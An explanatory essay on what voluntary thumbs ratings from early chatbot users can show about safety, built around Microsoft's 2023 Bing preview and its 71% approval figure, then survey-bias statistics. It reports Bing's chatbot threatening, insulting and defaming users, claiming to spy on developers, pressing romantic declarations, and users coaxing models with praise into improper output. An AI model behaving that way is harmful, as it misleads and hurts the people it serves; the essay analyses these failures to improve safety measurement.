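# What voluntary thumbs-up ratings from early adopters reveal about chatbot safety

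## The Bing preview and its 71 per cent approval figure

Many chatbots let users rate answers with optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies use these ratings to find bad answers and improve later versions, and they sometimes publish the results for a new product as a sign of how it is doing. Those early ratings come from preview users, who get the product before general release, usually by volunteering or joining a waitlist.

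During Microsoft's February 2023 preview of an AI-powered Bing search engine, the company published a 71 per cent approval figure within days of testers publishing conversations in which the chatbot had produced insults and threats. The preview raises two questions about whether voluntary ratings can show that a chatbot is safe enough to release more widely. One, an old question in survey statistics, is what a researcher can learn from people who chose to answer. The other is what a thumbs-up measures, since a person can like an answer that harms them.

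### February 2023

Microsoft opened a limited desktop preview of its new Bing on 7 February 2023, invited everyone else to join a waitlist, and announced that it would expand the preview to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023, *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*). The new Bing used a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Microsoft's *Bing preview experience guide*, some searches now brought up, on the ordinary results page, a summarised answer with links to its sources, and users could hold a conversation of any length on almost any subject in a separate chat tab.

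Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, published on 15 February, reported on seven days of testing with "a select set of people in over 169 countries". Feedback on the answers was mostly positive, "with 71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a 'thumbs up.'" Microsoft also reported that in chat sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with the tone its designers wanted. It thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Microsoft said this second effect took a lot of prompting, so most users would not encounter it.

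Some had already met it, including Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who spent two hours in the chat tab on the evening of 14 February. The Irish Times' *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023) reprints his account. The chatbot called itself Sydney, produced declarations of love, and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he asked for help buying a rake, it helped and then went back to the declarations. Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. A week earlier he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, so he would presumably have given it a thumbs-up then. He also acknowledged that he had pushed the system on purpose and that most people would use it for homework and shopping.

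The chatbot was more hostile to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien described a long conversation about its past mistakes in which the replies compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. The Associated Press also got defensive replies after only a handful of questions, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of a fault confined to sessions of 15 or more. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, posted one of its replies to him in *Sydney aka Bing found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*: "My rules are more important than not harming you". Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) rounds up several more cases, including a false claim to have spied on Microsoft's own developers through their webcams. However, The Verge,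 in a report excerpted in beSpacific's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*, observed that plenty of people were enjoying the spectacle.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user question plus one reply. It announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, and TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* confirms the date. Microsoft justified the cap with its own usage data, in which the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

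Many users then asked for longer chats. About four days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced higher limits of six turns per session and 60 per day. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), the daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and the limits rose to 10 per session and 120 per day on 8 March. They reached 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Microsoft said at several of these steps that it was working to restore long chats responsibly, and engineers may well have fixed much of the trouble in between. Still, the immediate pressure from user feedback was to loosen a restriction that Microsoft had introduced because of the chatbot's bad behaviour.

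Microsoft defended the episode by arguing that previews are meant to expose such behaviour. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, although the New York Times, in a report that SupplyChainBrain reprinted, pointed out that AI researchers already knew how chatbots could behave in probing personal conversations. But if the preview did expose problems, it did so through the conversations that people published, and Microsoft gave no sign that the thumbs ratings had alerted it to any.

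### What the 71% counted

An approval share is the number of thumbs-up ratings divided by all ratings, so it leaves out every answer that nobody rated. The rating rate is the fraction of answers or conversations that receive any rating. Microsoft published neither this rate nor the number of ratings, so readers cannot tell how much the 71% leaves out. Suppose Bing had shown a million answers in the first week and users had rated 1% of them. Then 71% would mean 7,100 thumbs up, 2,900 thumbs down and 990,000 unrated answers. The approval share could be the same if users had rated half of the answers.

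It is also unclear whether the 71% refers to people or ratings. "71% of you" sounds like people, and Knight's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing* reports the figure as 71 percent of users. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reports it as 71% of the feedback received. The two percentages can differ widely. If nine people each press thumbs-up once and a tenth presses thumbs-down on 21 answers, 90% of the raters approve but only 30% of the ratings are positive. Counting people also requires a rule for classifying someone who liked one answer and disliked the next, and Microsoft gave none.

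Microsoft used the figure again a week later, in *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, published on 22 February, this time as "71% of testers". Taken literally, that would mean nearly three quarters of everyone in the preview had given an optional thumbs-up, which is possible but hard to believe. More likely the figure describes the testers who gave ratings, or the ratings themselves. By then the preview had also grown past a million people and the chat feature had a cap, but Microsoft did not say whether it had recalculated the figure or just repeated it.

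The most important limit of the 71% figure is that it probably covers the summarised answers on the results page and leaves out chat, where the worst failures happened. In the 22 February post, Microsoft listed Search, Answers, Chat and Creation as separate features and attached the figure to "search and answers capabilities". The first-week post also put search and answers under one heading and chat under another. Microsoft told preview users in the guide that there were thumbs buttons throughout Bing, so it presumably had ratings of chat replies too, but it did not publish an approval share for them. It also directed anyone who saw harmful content to a separate flag icon or a feedback button, so users who reported a threatening reply that way might never have rated it.

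Measuring safety requires a different quantity, the harmful-interaction rate, which is the fraction of interactions, in a stated unit and period, that meet a written definition of harm. The unit can be a message, a conversation or a user, and the choice changes the rate. In an invented preview, 500 people hold two conversations each, and every conversation contains three answers. Five conversations, each with a different person, turn abusive, and two of the answers in each are abusive. The harmful-interaction rate is then 0.33% of answers (10 in 3,000), 0.5% of conversations (5 in 1,000) or 1% of users (5 in 500). No single unit suits every purpose, but the message is a poor one for a chatbot whose problems build up over an hour. Much of what disturbed Roose was that the chatbot kept repeating its declarations.

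The definition of harm matters just as much, and people disagreed about it immediately in the Bing case. Microsoft described replies that departed from its designed tone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. An analyst who followed Microsoft's wording would classify the murder accusation as a problem of style, while one who followed Narayanan would count it as a harm, so they would report different rates of harm from the same records.

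Microsoft came closest to stating a rate in an NPR report, WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, called the incidents "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million "tester previews". The handful seems to count conversations that had come to the company's attention, many of them because a journalist published them, while the million seems to count users. A handful in a million might be right, but Mehdi did not say that anyone had checked the remaining conversations.

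Before the cap, about 1% of conversations had "50+ messages", but Microsoft did not specify whether that count included Bing's replies. If it did, these conversations had at least 25 or so questions; if not, they had at least 50. Either way, they were well past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The true share of conversations at risk was higher than 1%, since those with 15 to 25 questions also belong in that group. Most of them may have been harmless, but 1% is 10,000 conversations in every million, enough that a rare and serious failure could still occur.

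### From the public to the people who rated

Any claim about wider release needs a target population, meaning the full set of interactions it covers. For Bing, this could be every conversation in the first month after Microsoft dropped the waitlist in May 2023. The ratings behind the 71% came from a group several steps removed from that population. The table shows those steps, based on the admission rules Mehdi announced on 15 February (reported by the technology news site Thurrott, 2023) and any group sizes Microsoft disclosed.

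| Group | How people got into it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Later users | Choosing to use Bing after general release | "Millions", in Microsoft's plans |
| Waitlist applicants | Hearing of the preview and signing up with a personal Microsoft account | "Multiple millions" by 15 February |
| Preview users | Admission by Microsoft, with priority for people who had Bing and Edge (Microsoft's browser) as their defaults and the Bing mobile app installed | Over one million by 22 February; no figure for the first week |
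| Raters | Seeing an AI-powered answer and choosing to press a thumb | No figure |

Each step favoured certain people. Signing up took curiosity about a new AI product, and Microsoft's priority rule favoured existing customers. Microsoft noted in *The new Bing* (2023), its April account of the product's safeguards, that holders of child accounts could not sign up. The software also determined which searches received a summarised answer. Microsoft was still experimenting with how often these answers appeared, and many simple searches, such as a query about the weather, brought up only a conventional results page.

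A filter biases a result only if the people who pass through it differ from the rest in what is being measured, and these filters may have been less selective than they appear. Microsoft reported in *The New Bing and Edge – Progress from First Month*, from March 2023, that roughly a third of the preview's active users were new to Bing, so the priority rule had not limited the preview to loyal customers. However, that figure dates from after the expansion, and Microsoft published no such breakdown for the first week, when the 71% was recorded. The same post said that roughly a third of daily preview users used chat each day, with about three chats per session on average. Most early use was therefore brief and much of it did not involve chat, which helps explain how the same preview could produce both a favourable approval share and O'Brien's transcript.

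### The argument from approval to safety

The inference that would take someone from the 71% to a decision about release can be set out in four premises.

1. Preview users use the product as later users will.
2. People who rate answers judge them as the people who do not rate would.
3. An answer that somebody approved did no harm.
4. A high approval share means that severe harm is rare enough.

Therefore wider release is safe.

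Microsoft did not make this argument. It announced on 7 February, before any preview ratings existed, that it planned to admit millions of people, and when it explained in April how it assessed harm, it did not mention approval ratings as a measure of safety. It described experts' attempts to provoke harmful output before and after the preview opened, as well as an automated test. In that test, one program simulated a user by following templates that experts had written, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model labelled the resulting conversations for harmful content. Microsoft had refined the labelling instructions until GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of people. This method tests how well the safeguards work in the kinds of conversation the experts thought of. It checks for harm directly, though it does not measure how often harm occurs in real use.

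Microsoft treated approval as a reason to expand. On 22 February it wrote that it had let in more than a million people "based on strong and positive product feedback and engagement", and it cited the 71% figure three sentences later. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, noted that the move to phones announced that day came less than a week after the major fixes. When Microsoft removed the waitlist in May, it again thanked customers for their "adoption, engagement and feedback" in *Announcing the next wave of AI innovation with Microsoft Bing and Edge* and said it was ready for the next step, though it also mentioned safeguards added during the preview. A reader could easily take the ratings as an endorsement of the product. User approval also influenced OpenAI's 2025 release of a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew that year.

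Suppose the first three premises hold, so that later users behave exactly like preview users, silent users judge exactly like raters, and no approved answer ever hurts anyone. Suppose also that the 71% counts ratings and covers chat. Then at least 71% of future answers will be harmless. The other 29% could be dull, wrong, slow to load or dangerous, because a thumbs-down does not distinguish between them. Microsoft counted more than 45 million chats in the preview's first month, and a ceiling of 29% would allow about 13 million of them to be harmful. Nobody thinks the real number was anywhere near that, but the reasons for thinking so don't come from the approval share. The argument depends entirely on the fourth premise to get from 29% down to a tolerable rate of severe harm.

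## Who joins early and who leaves a rating

The first two premises are that preview users resemble later users and that users who leave ratings resemble those who don't. Survey researchers distinguish incomplete coverage, volunteer bias and nonresponse bias, and a chatbot preview can have all three at once.

Incomplete coverage means that part of the target population had no chance of entering the data. People with child accounts could not join the Bing preview, so its ratings contained nothing about how the chatbot treated them. Usage statistics can have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage, and the company warns that this probably makes business and technical use look rarer than it is.

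Volunteer bias arises when the people who choose to take part differ from those who could have but didn't. Someone who joins a waitlist in the first week because they follow AI news may ask a chatbot very different things than someone who comes across it in their browser a year later.

Nonresponse bias arises among people who have already joined the preview, when those who rate answers differ from those who don't. If the users who don't rate tend to think worse of the answers, the approval share comes out too high. William Cochran described a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers in which, unusually, the researchers knew how many trees every grower owned. The 300 who replied to the first mailing had 456 trees on average, against 329 for all growers. Two more mailings lowered the average among all who had replied to 385, which was still too high because the 59% who never replied had the fewest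 trees on average. A company with optional thumbs buttons is worse off than these researchers, because it usually has only the equivalent of the first mailing and no record of what the silent users thought.

These problems need different fixes. A reminder to rate might reduce nonresponse, but it cannot reach people who never signed up. Admitting everyone on the waitlist would still exclude people who never joined it.

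### Who signs up

Psychologists noticed volunteer bias early because so many of their experiments relied on volunteers. Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow compiled hundreds of results comparing volunteers with non-volunteers. In 24 of 26 studies, the volunteers were significantly better educated. They also tended to be more sociable, of higher social class and more eager for other people's approval. Somewhat weaker evidence suggested that they were more unconventional and more drawn to excitement. Interest in the topic was among the best-supported reasons for volunteering.

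Most of that research used laboratory experiments and questionnaires, decades before chatbots, so it applies to a waitlist only by analogy. It does fit the picture of early adopters as educated, curious people who enjoy trying odd things. I can't say as easily whether such people rate generously. Education might help them spot an invented citation, but when Rosnow and his colleagues compared volunteers with nonvolunteers in experiments on persuasion and learning, the volunteers went along more readily with what the researcher seemed to want.

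In *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt (2008) studied book reviews on Amazon and found that ratings often started high and drifted down. They suggested that a book's first buyers are disproportionately people whose tastes it suits, such as fans of the author, and that later readers of the reviews don't fully correct for this. Their model also allows early buyers to be harder to please than later ones, so early ratings could instead be too low. Changes in Bing's ratings are harder to interpret because Microsoft was altering it every week, while a book stays the same as its readers change. A falling approval share could reflect a new audience, a worse product or both.

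ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a chatbot's audience changing. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a representative sample of consumer conversations and found that early adopters were disproportionately male. A United Nations University summary of the same research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts the share of early users with typically masculine names at about 80%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Names are a rough guide to gender, but misclassified names are unlikely to explain such a large change.

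People's use of ChatGPT also changed. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of all messages in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later, even though work messages were also growing fast. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at around the same time, so newcomers account for only a minority of it. This is a problem for the first premise, because even preview users who matched the later public perfectly in age, gender and occupation could use the product differently a year later.

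The shift matters for safety because answers to personal questions often get fewer checks. If a chatbot gets a spreadsheet formula wrong at work, the total may look odd or a colleague may catch it. A person who asks whether to stop taking a medicine or leave a partner may act on the reply alone, and the chatbot has heard only their side. Some of the possible harms also build up over weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users and measured their loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and time spent with real people. If most people in a preview ask for code and search results, few of their conversations would carry these risks.

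Non-work use includes recipes, homework and shopping as well as intimate conversations. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the 2.5 billion messages a day that United Nations University reports, that is nearly 50 million a day. Early users probably had some of these conversations too, but a preview may have too few of them to reveal a problem that affects one in ten thousand.

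Later users of a chatbot can be more demanding than earlier ones, as happened with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the renamed successor to Bing Chat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed little over the same period. The shift came mainly from new users, who did more of the complex tasks typical of heavy users than people who had joined a few months earlier. Even those earlier users had arrived more than a year after the 2023 preview, so the study doesn't show how the original testers compared.

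It also seems to conflict with the ChatGPT data on whether people change how they use chatbots. This may be partly because Hicke and Tomlinson tracked individuals over six months, while the ChatGPT figures describe whole sign-up groups over a year. A group's mix of messages can change because some members stop using the product and others use it more. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the first premise. Whether new users bring new uses or existing users develop them, ratings from the first week describe a pattern of use that will not last.

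Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot conversations with WildChat, a public dataset whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. WildChat's mix of tasks and topics looked more like that of Copilot's most active users than that of its least active, with plenty of programming and creative writing and very little travel or shopping. Some of the gap between WildChat and Copilot may come from differences in how the researchers processed the two datasets, and some WildChat traffic came from automated scripts. Even so, an analyst who treated these volunteers' chats as typical of chatbot use would be badly misled.

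Heavy users could plausibly push approval up. Microsoft estimated Copilot users' satisfaction from what they wrote and found that satisfaction rose most when users completed complex tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active users had more completed conversations. That second finding is uncertain because two people who labelled the same conversations for completion agreed only 62% of the time. If it holds, a preview that attracts enthusiasts will look better than the product the public later gets.

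### Who presses a button

Even if preview users were representative, their ratings could still be unrepresentative, because most users will not rate most answers. The closest well-studied parallel is again the online review. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?*, Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang (2006) found that ratings for about half of the Amazon products they examined had two peaks, with many reviews at the top of the scale, a smaller cluster at the bottom and few in between. When the researchers asked people to rate a product, the scores clustered in the middle. They argued that people write reviews to "brag" or to "moan", and that someone who found a product merely adequate has no reason to do either. The average of the written reviews can therefore reflect an opinion that hardly anyone holds.

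Rating with a thumb takes less effort than writing a review, which should draw in more people with mild opinions. But there is no middle option, so someone who would have given three stars out of five has to choose thumbs up, choose thumbs down or leave the answer unrated, which is easiest.

Published rating rates for chatbots are scarce and vary widely. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 developers using Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns over nine weeks. Users rated a larger share of messages from BlenderBot 3, which Meta put on a public website in 2022 partly to learn from its users. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), they gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. Rates were higher still in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building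 conversational programs, where the system asked each user for a score from 1 to 5 at the end. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes one entry, which had 160,210 conversations of three or more turns in a month.

| Product | How it asked | Messages or turns rated | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | Optional thumbs on each answer | 0.6% | 2% |
| BlenderBot 3 | Optional thumbs on each answer | 4.8% | 19% |
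| Sounding Board | A question at the end of the conversation | Did not ask | 43% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. People who visited BlenderBot's website had come to try out a research project, while developers using Cider had work to finish, and this alone might explain the gap between them. The rating rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. About 31% of BlenderBot's users rated something, but more than 95% of its messages went unrated. Users approved of 54% of the messages they rated.

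Asking every user for a rating evidently gets more replies than waiting for them to click, but those who reply are still a self-selected group. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that less than half of Alexa Prize conversations received a score because the other users quit without giving one. The low scores of people who shut the program off in irritation are therefore missing. Among those who did rate Sounding Board, 40% gave a 5, 37% gave a 3 or 4, and 23% gave a 1 or 2. Middle scores were much more common than in a typical set of Amazon reviews, as one would expect if a direct question brings in people with moderate views. Even these scores were erratic, since some clearly bad conversations got good ratings, and *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no correlation between the scores and the praise or complaints users voiced during the conversation.

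Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons at some point, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half of the times they used ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the buttons, though the association was weak. Among 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third said they did not know they could, which was the most common reason. Some missing ratings therefore don't indicate whether the user was satisfied.

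The difference between this result and Cider's 0.6% may partly reflect how Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited. They used AI forums, their own social media accounts and a paid survey site, where they screened people partly on whether they had submitted feedback. They say their sample does not represent any wider group. People also chose whether to answer the survey, and those who like giving feedback were presumably more willing to do so.

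The design of the rating buttons affects the kind of feedback users give as well as the amount. In May 2023, either thumb in ChatGPT opened a text box with a few checkboxes, and by a year later a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaints. Users could not revise a rating after submitting it, even if they came to regret following advice they had rated highly. The survey's respondents mostly saw the feedback tools as a way to improve performance. Among those who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common main reason, although OpenAI had asked users at ChatGPT's launch to report harmful outputs.

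BlenderBot's interface prompted users for a reason after a thumbs-down but not after a thumbs-up. This small extra step might discourage disapproval, but it makes the ratings much more useful. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of the larger version disliked about 3% of its messages and chose "rude or inappropriate" for 0.16%, or roughly 15 messages out of 9,197. Most of the other complaints were about replies that were off topic or made no sense. Without the menu of reasons, the ratings would not have distinguished rude replies from other disliked ones. Bing used a flag separate from the thumbs to distinguish harmful content from other complaints.

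### Which way the bias runs

Voluntary ratings can overstate or understate how much users like a chatbot, depending on who chooses to rate. Suppose users like 8,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers, a true approval rate of 80%. If annoyed users are more likely to click, so that 4% of the disliked answers get a thumbs-down and 1% of the liked ones get a thumbs-up, the company collects 80 of each and reports 50% approval. If satisfied users are more likely to click, so that 2% of the liked answers get a thumbs-up and 1% of the disliked ones get a thumbs-down, it collects 160 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down and reports 89%.

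Real chatbot conversations contain evidence for both patterns. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback that people type into the chat, such as praise, corrections and repeated requests. In its 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. The definition is broad, since rephrasing a question counts as a complaint, but typed feedback still clearly leans negative. Cider's developers also expressed more displeasure than pleasure in their messages. In BlenderBot's optional ratings, by contrast, thumbs-up narrowly outnumbered thumbs-down. A company's users can therefore seem more or less satisfied depending on which kind of feedback it counts. Typed complaints cover far more of the conversations than thumbs do, but satisfied users often leave without saying anything.

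Ratings are even less reliable for harmful conversations, because what makes a conversation harmful can also determine whether anyone complains. The three invented users below illustrate this.

Ines asks about train times and corrects a wrong date, and the chatbot responds with a string of insults. She knows at once that something is wrong, and she can see the thumbs-down button. She is the most likely of the three to press it, although she might use a flag icon, post a screenshot or close the window instead.

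Tom is in a mental health crisis. Late at night, he spends three hours with a chatbot that repeatedly agrees that his family is plotting against him. He doesn't think the answers are bad, and he probably isn't thinking about rating them. If he did rate them, he might well give a thumbs-up.

Karl has the chatbot write abusive messages, which he sends to a former colleague from fake accounts. He gets what he wanted and has good reason not to draw attention to the exchange. The colleague suffers but never sees a rating button.

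These three harmful conversations produce at most one thumbs-down. If Karl is pleased enough to rate, they also produce one thumbs-up, for an approval share of 50%. Some evidence suggests that people like Karl do express approval. Liu and colleagues found that requests that came before positive feedback scored slightly higher for toxicity than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing improper requests, and some used praise to coax it into doing more. This is weak evidence even about typed praise, because the difference was small and the program that picked out the examples missed many instances of feedback, and the study did not measure thumbs ratings. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat a thumbs-up on a conversation like Karl's as reassuring.

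A higher rating rate would help less than expected, because the added ratings might come from more people like Ines. Tom and Karl might never give a thumbs-down, even if they saw a reminder after every answer.

### Early adopters as testers

Defenders of previews can reasonably answer much of this by saying that early adopters are useful because they are unusual: they push a product harder than ordinary users will. Roose and von Hagen did so with Bing, and the unconventional, excitement-seeking volunteers Rosenthal and Rosnow described are the kind of people one would expect to try it. Companies sometimes encourage this too. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits for useful feedback, including reports of risks. Defenders can argue that if such a crowd finds little wrong, the general public should be safe.

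One conversation is enough to prove that a chatbot can threaten someone, even if the person who obtained it wasn't a typical user. A few hundred determined testers may therefore be more useful for discovering failures than a million people asking about the weather, and a company that wants to find failures should recruit them.

Estimating how common a failure is requires comparing the number of harmful conversations with the total number of conversations of the kind that later users will have. Enthusiastic testers distort this estimate because they provoke more failures, which would make the preview look worse than ordinary use. Their testing may not reveal failures that depend on a user being lonely, ill or credulous for weeks, since few people test a chatbot under those conditions. Approval ratings also don't necessarily reflect the failures testers find, because a tester who finally gets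 the chatbot to misbehave may be delighted and press the thumbs-up.

A hypothetical preview shows how the two errors can offset each other in the overall rate. Suppose 10% of its conversations are deliberate probing, and 2% of those turn harmful. The rest are ordinary use, where 0.1% turn harmful, so the overall rate is 0.29%. After release, probing falls to 1% of conversations, but long talks about personal troubles, which the preview lacked, make up 5%, and 3% of those turn harmful. The overall rate is now 0.26%, close to the preview's, but the harm has different sources. Probing accounted for more than two thirds of it in the preview, while talks about personal troubles account for more than half after release. Fixing every fault that the probers found would have lowered the release rate only from 0.26% to 0.24%.

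## How selective rating distorts an average, and whether reweighting repairs it

A company whose users like 80% of its answers might report 50% approval or 89%, depending on which users press the buttons. To calculate the reported approval, let Y be 1 for an answer that satisfied the user and 0 for one that didn't, and let p be the chance that the user rates it. Assume for now that everyone who rates presses the button that matches their opinion. The expected number of ratings is the sum of p over all answers, and the expected number of thumbs-up is the sum of p × Y. With a few hundred ratings or more, the approval share will be close to the mean of p × Y divided by the mean of p.

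The covariance of p and Y measures how far the two rise and fall together. It equals the mean of p × Y minus the mean of p times the mean of Y. Since the mean of Y is just the true share of satisfying answers, a line of algebra gives:

*approval share − true share satisfied = covariance of p and Y ÷ mean of p*

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, the covariance is zero and the approval share is right apart from chance, even if only one user in a thousand rates. Because the covariance is divided by the mean of p, even a tiny covariance can cause a large error when few answers are rated. When users rate 1% of answers, a covariance of 0.002 puts the approval share off by 20 points.

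Thumbs have only two values, which allows a simpler version. Call the number of satisfying answers for every unsatisfying one the true odds of approval, and the number of thumbs-up for every thumbs-down the observed odds. Then:

*observed odds = true odds × (satisfied users' rating rate ÷ dissatisfied users' rating rate)*

By this formula, Bing's 71% is compatible with very different levels of user satisfaction. Suppose Bing gave a million answers and 60% of them satisfied the user. If satisfied users rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.2%, Microsoft receives 12,000 thumbs-up and 4,800 thumbs-down, an approval share of 71.4%, which is 11.4 points too high. (In the covariance formula, this error is 0.00192 divided by 0.0168.) Now suppose that 85% of the answers satisfied the user, but satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 2.3%. Microsoft receives 8,500 thumbs-up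 and 3,450 thumbs-down, an approval share of 71.1%, which also rounds to 71% but is nearly 14 points too low.

| True share of answers that satisfy | What would turn it into 71% |
|---|---|
| 40% | Satisfied users rate 3.7 times as readily |
| 60% | Satisfied users rate 1.6 times as readily |
| 71% | Both groups rate equally readily |
| 85% | Dissatisfied users rate 2.3 times as readily |
| 95% | Dissatisfied users rate 7.8 times as readily |

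Some of these rows are more plausible than others, but the 71% itself gives no reason to prefer one.

An analyst could make no assumption about the users who didn't rate. In the 60% example, 983,200 of the million answers have no rating, so the share that satisfied the user could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all the unrated answers disappointed, to 99.5%, if they all pleased. The ratings alone can't rule out either extreme, though both are implausible. The gap between them always equals the share of answers without a rating, and only an assumption about the people who didn't rate can narrow it. Assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied users differ by at most a factor of three in how readily they rate gives a range of about 45% to 88%, which is still too wide to tell a poor product from a good one.

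### Why more ratings don't help

Companies with popular products collect ratings by the thousand, and a big number is reassuring. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it shouldn't be. He rewrote the error of a sample average as a product of three terms:

*error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ*

For thumbs, ρ is the correlation, across all answers, between receiving a rating and satisfying the user. The fraction of answers rated is f, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction, which can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no quantity. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the ratings came about, as long as they are sincere. The number of ratings affects the result only through f.

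If users rate 10,000 of a million answers, f is 0.01. If the correlation is also 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × roughly 0.5, or about five percentage points. A random sample of 100 answers typically has an error of about the same size, so the 10,000 volunteered ratings are about as accurate as 100 random ones. Meng's formula for this effective sample size, f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ², gives 101.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between satisfaction and rating can distort the average. In a preview where 60% of answers satisfy, that correlation arises if satisfied users rate 1.08% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.88%. The company would then report 64.8% approval. With 10,000 ratings, the usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be about one point either way, so the company would be confident in a figure that was 4.8 points too high. If the preview grew tenfold and users kept rating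 at the same rates, the company would have 100,000 ratings, the same 64.8% and a margin of 0.3 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The 100,000 ratings would still estimate approval only about as accurately as 100 random ones.

The selection in the two 71% examples is stronger than that. The 16,800 ratings of the mediocre product give about as accurate an average as 18 random ratings would, and the 11,950 ratings of the good product are equivalent to about seven.

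If a company persuaded users to rate half of all answers and the correlation stayed at 0.01, those ratings would estimate the average as accurately as 10,000 random ones. But when rating was optional on BlenderBot and Cider Chat, users rated less than 5% of messages.

Meng developed the argument partly to explain the polls before the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey from that year, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He could calculate the correlation only because the election had revealed the true vote, and a chatbot company has no equivalent result for its users. The responses alone aren't enough to estimate it, because they include no data on people who didn't respond.

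### Large surveys that missed

The most famous case is also from an election. The Literary Digest was an American magazine whose polls had picked the winner of every presidential race since 1916. In 1936 it mailed ten million cards asking people how they would vote. The magazine said these went to a quarter of the country's voters, according to the teaching website History Matters. Almost 2.4 million cards came back. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, put Franklin Roosevelt's support at 41% in the poll and 60.8% in the election.

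The conventional explanation, as the researcher Dominic Lusinchi calls it, is that the magazine took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, which favoured richer and more Republican households. Chance and colleagues add that people who wanted Roosevelt out may have been keener to post the card. The magazine's 1928 poll had already overstated the Republican vote in every state, but the Republican won anyway, and the Digest kept citing its record and the size of its sample.

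A more recent failure is easier to measure because official records gave the true figure each week. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with the government's count of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by spring 2021. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. The Census Bureau ran another by email and text message, with about 75,000 people per wave. For the third, the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people at a time from a panel Ipsos had recruited by writing to randomly chosen addresses.

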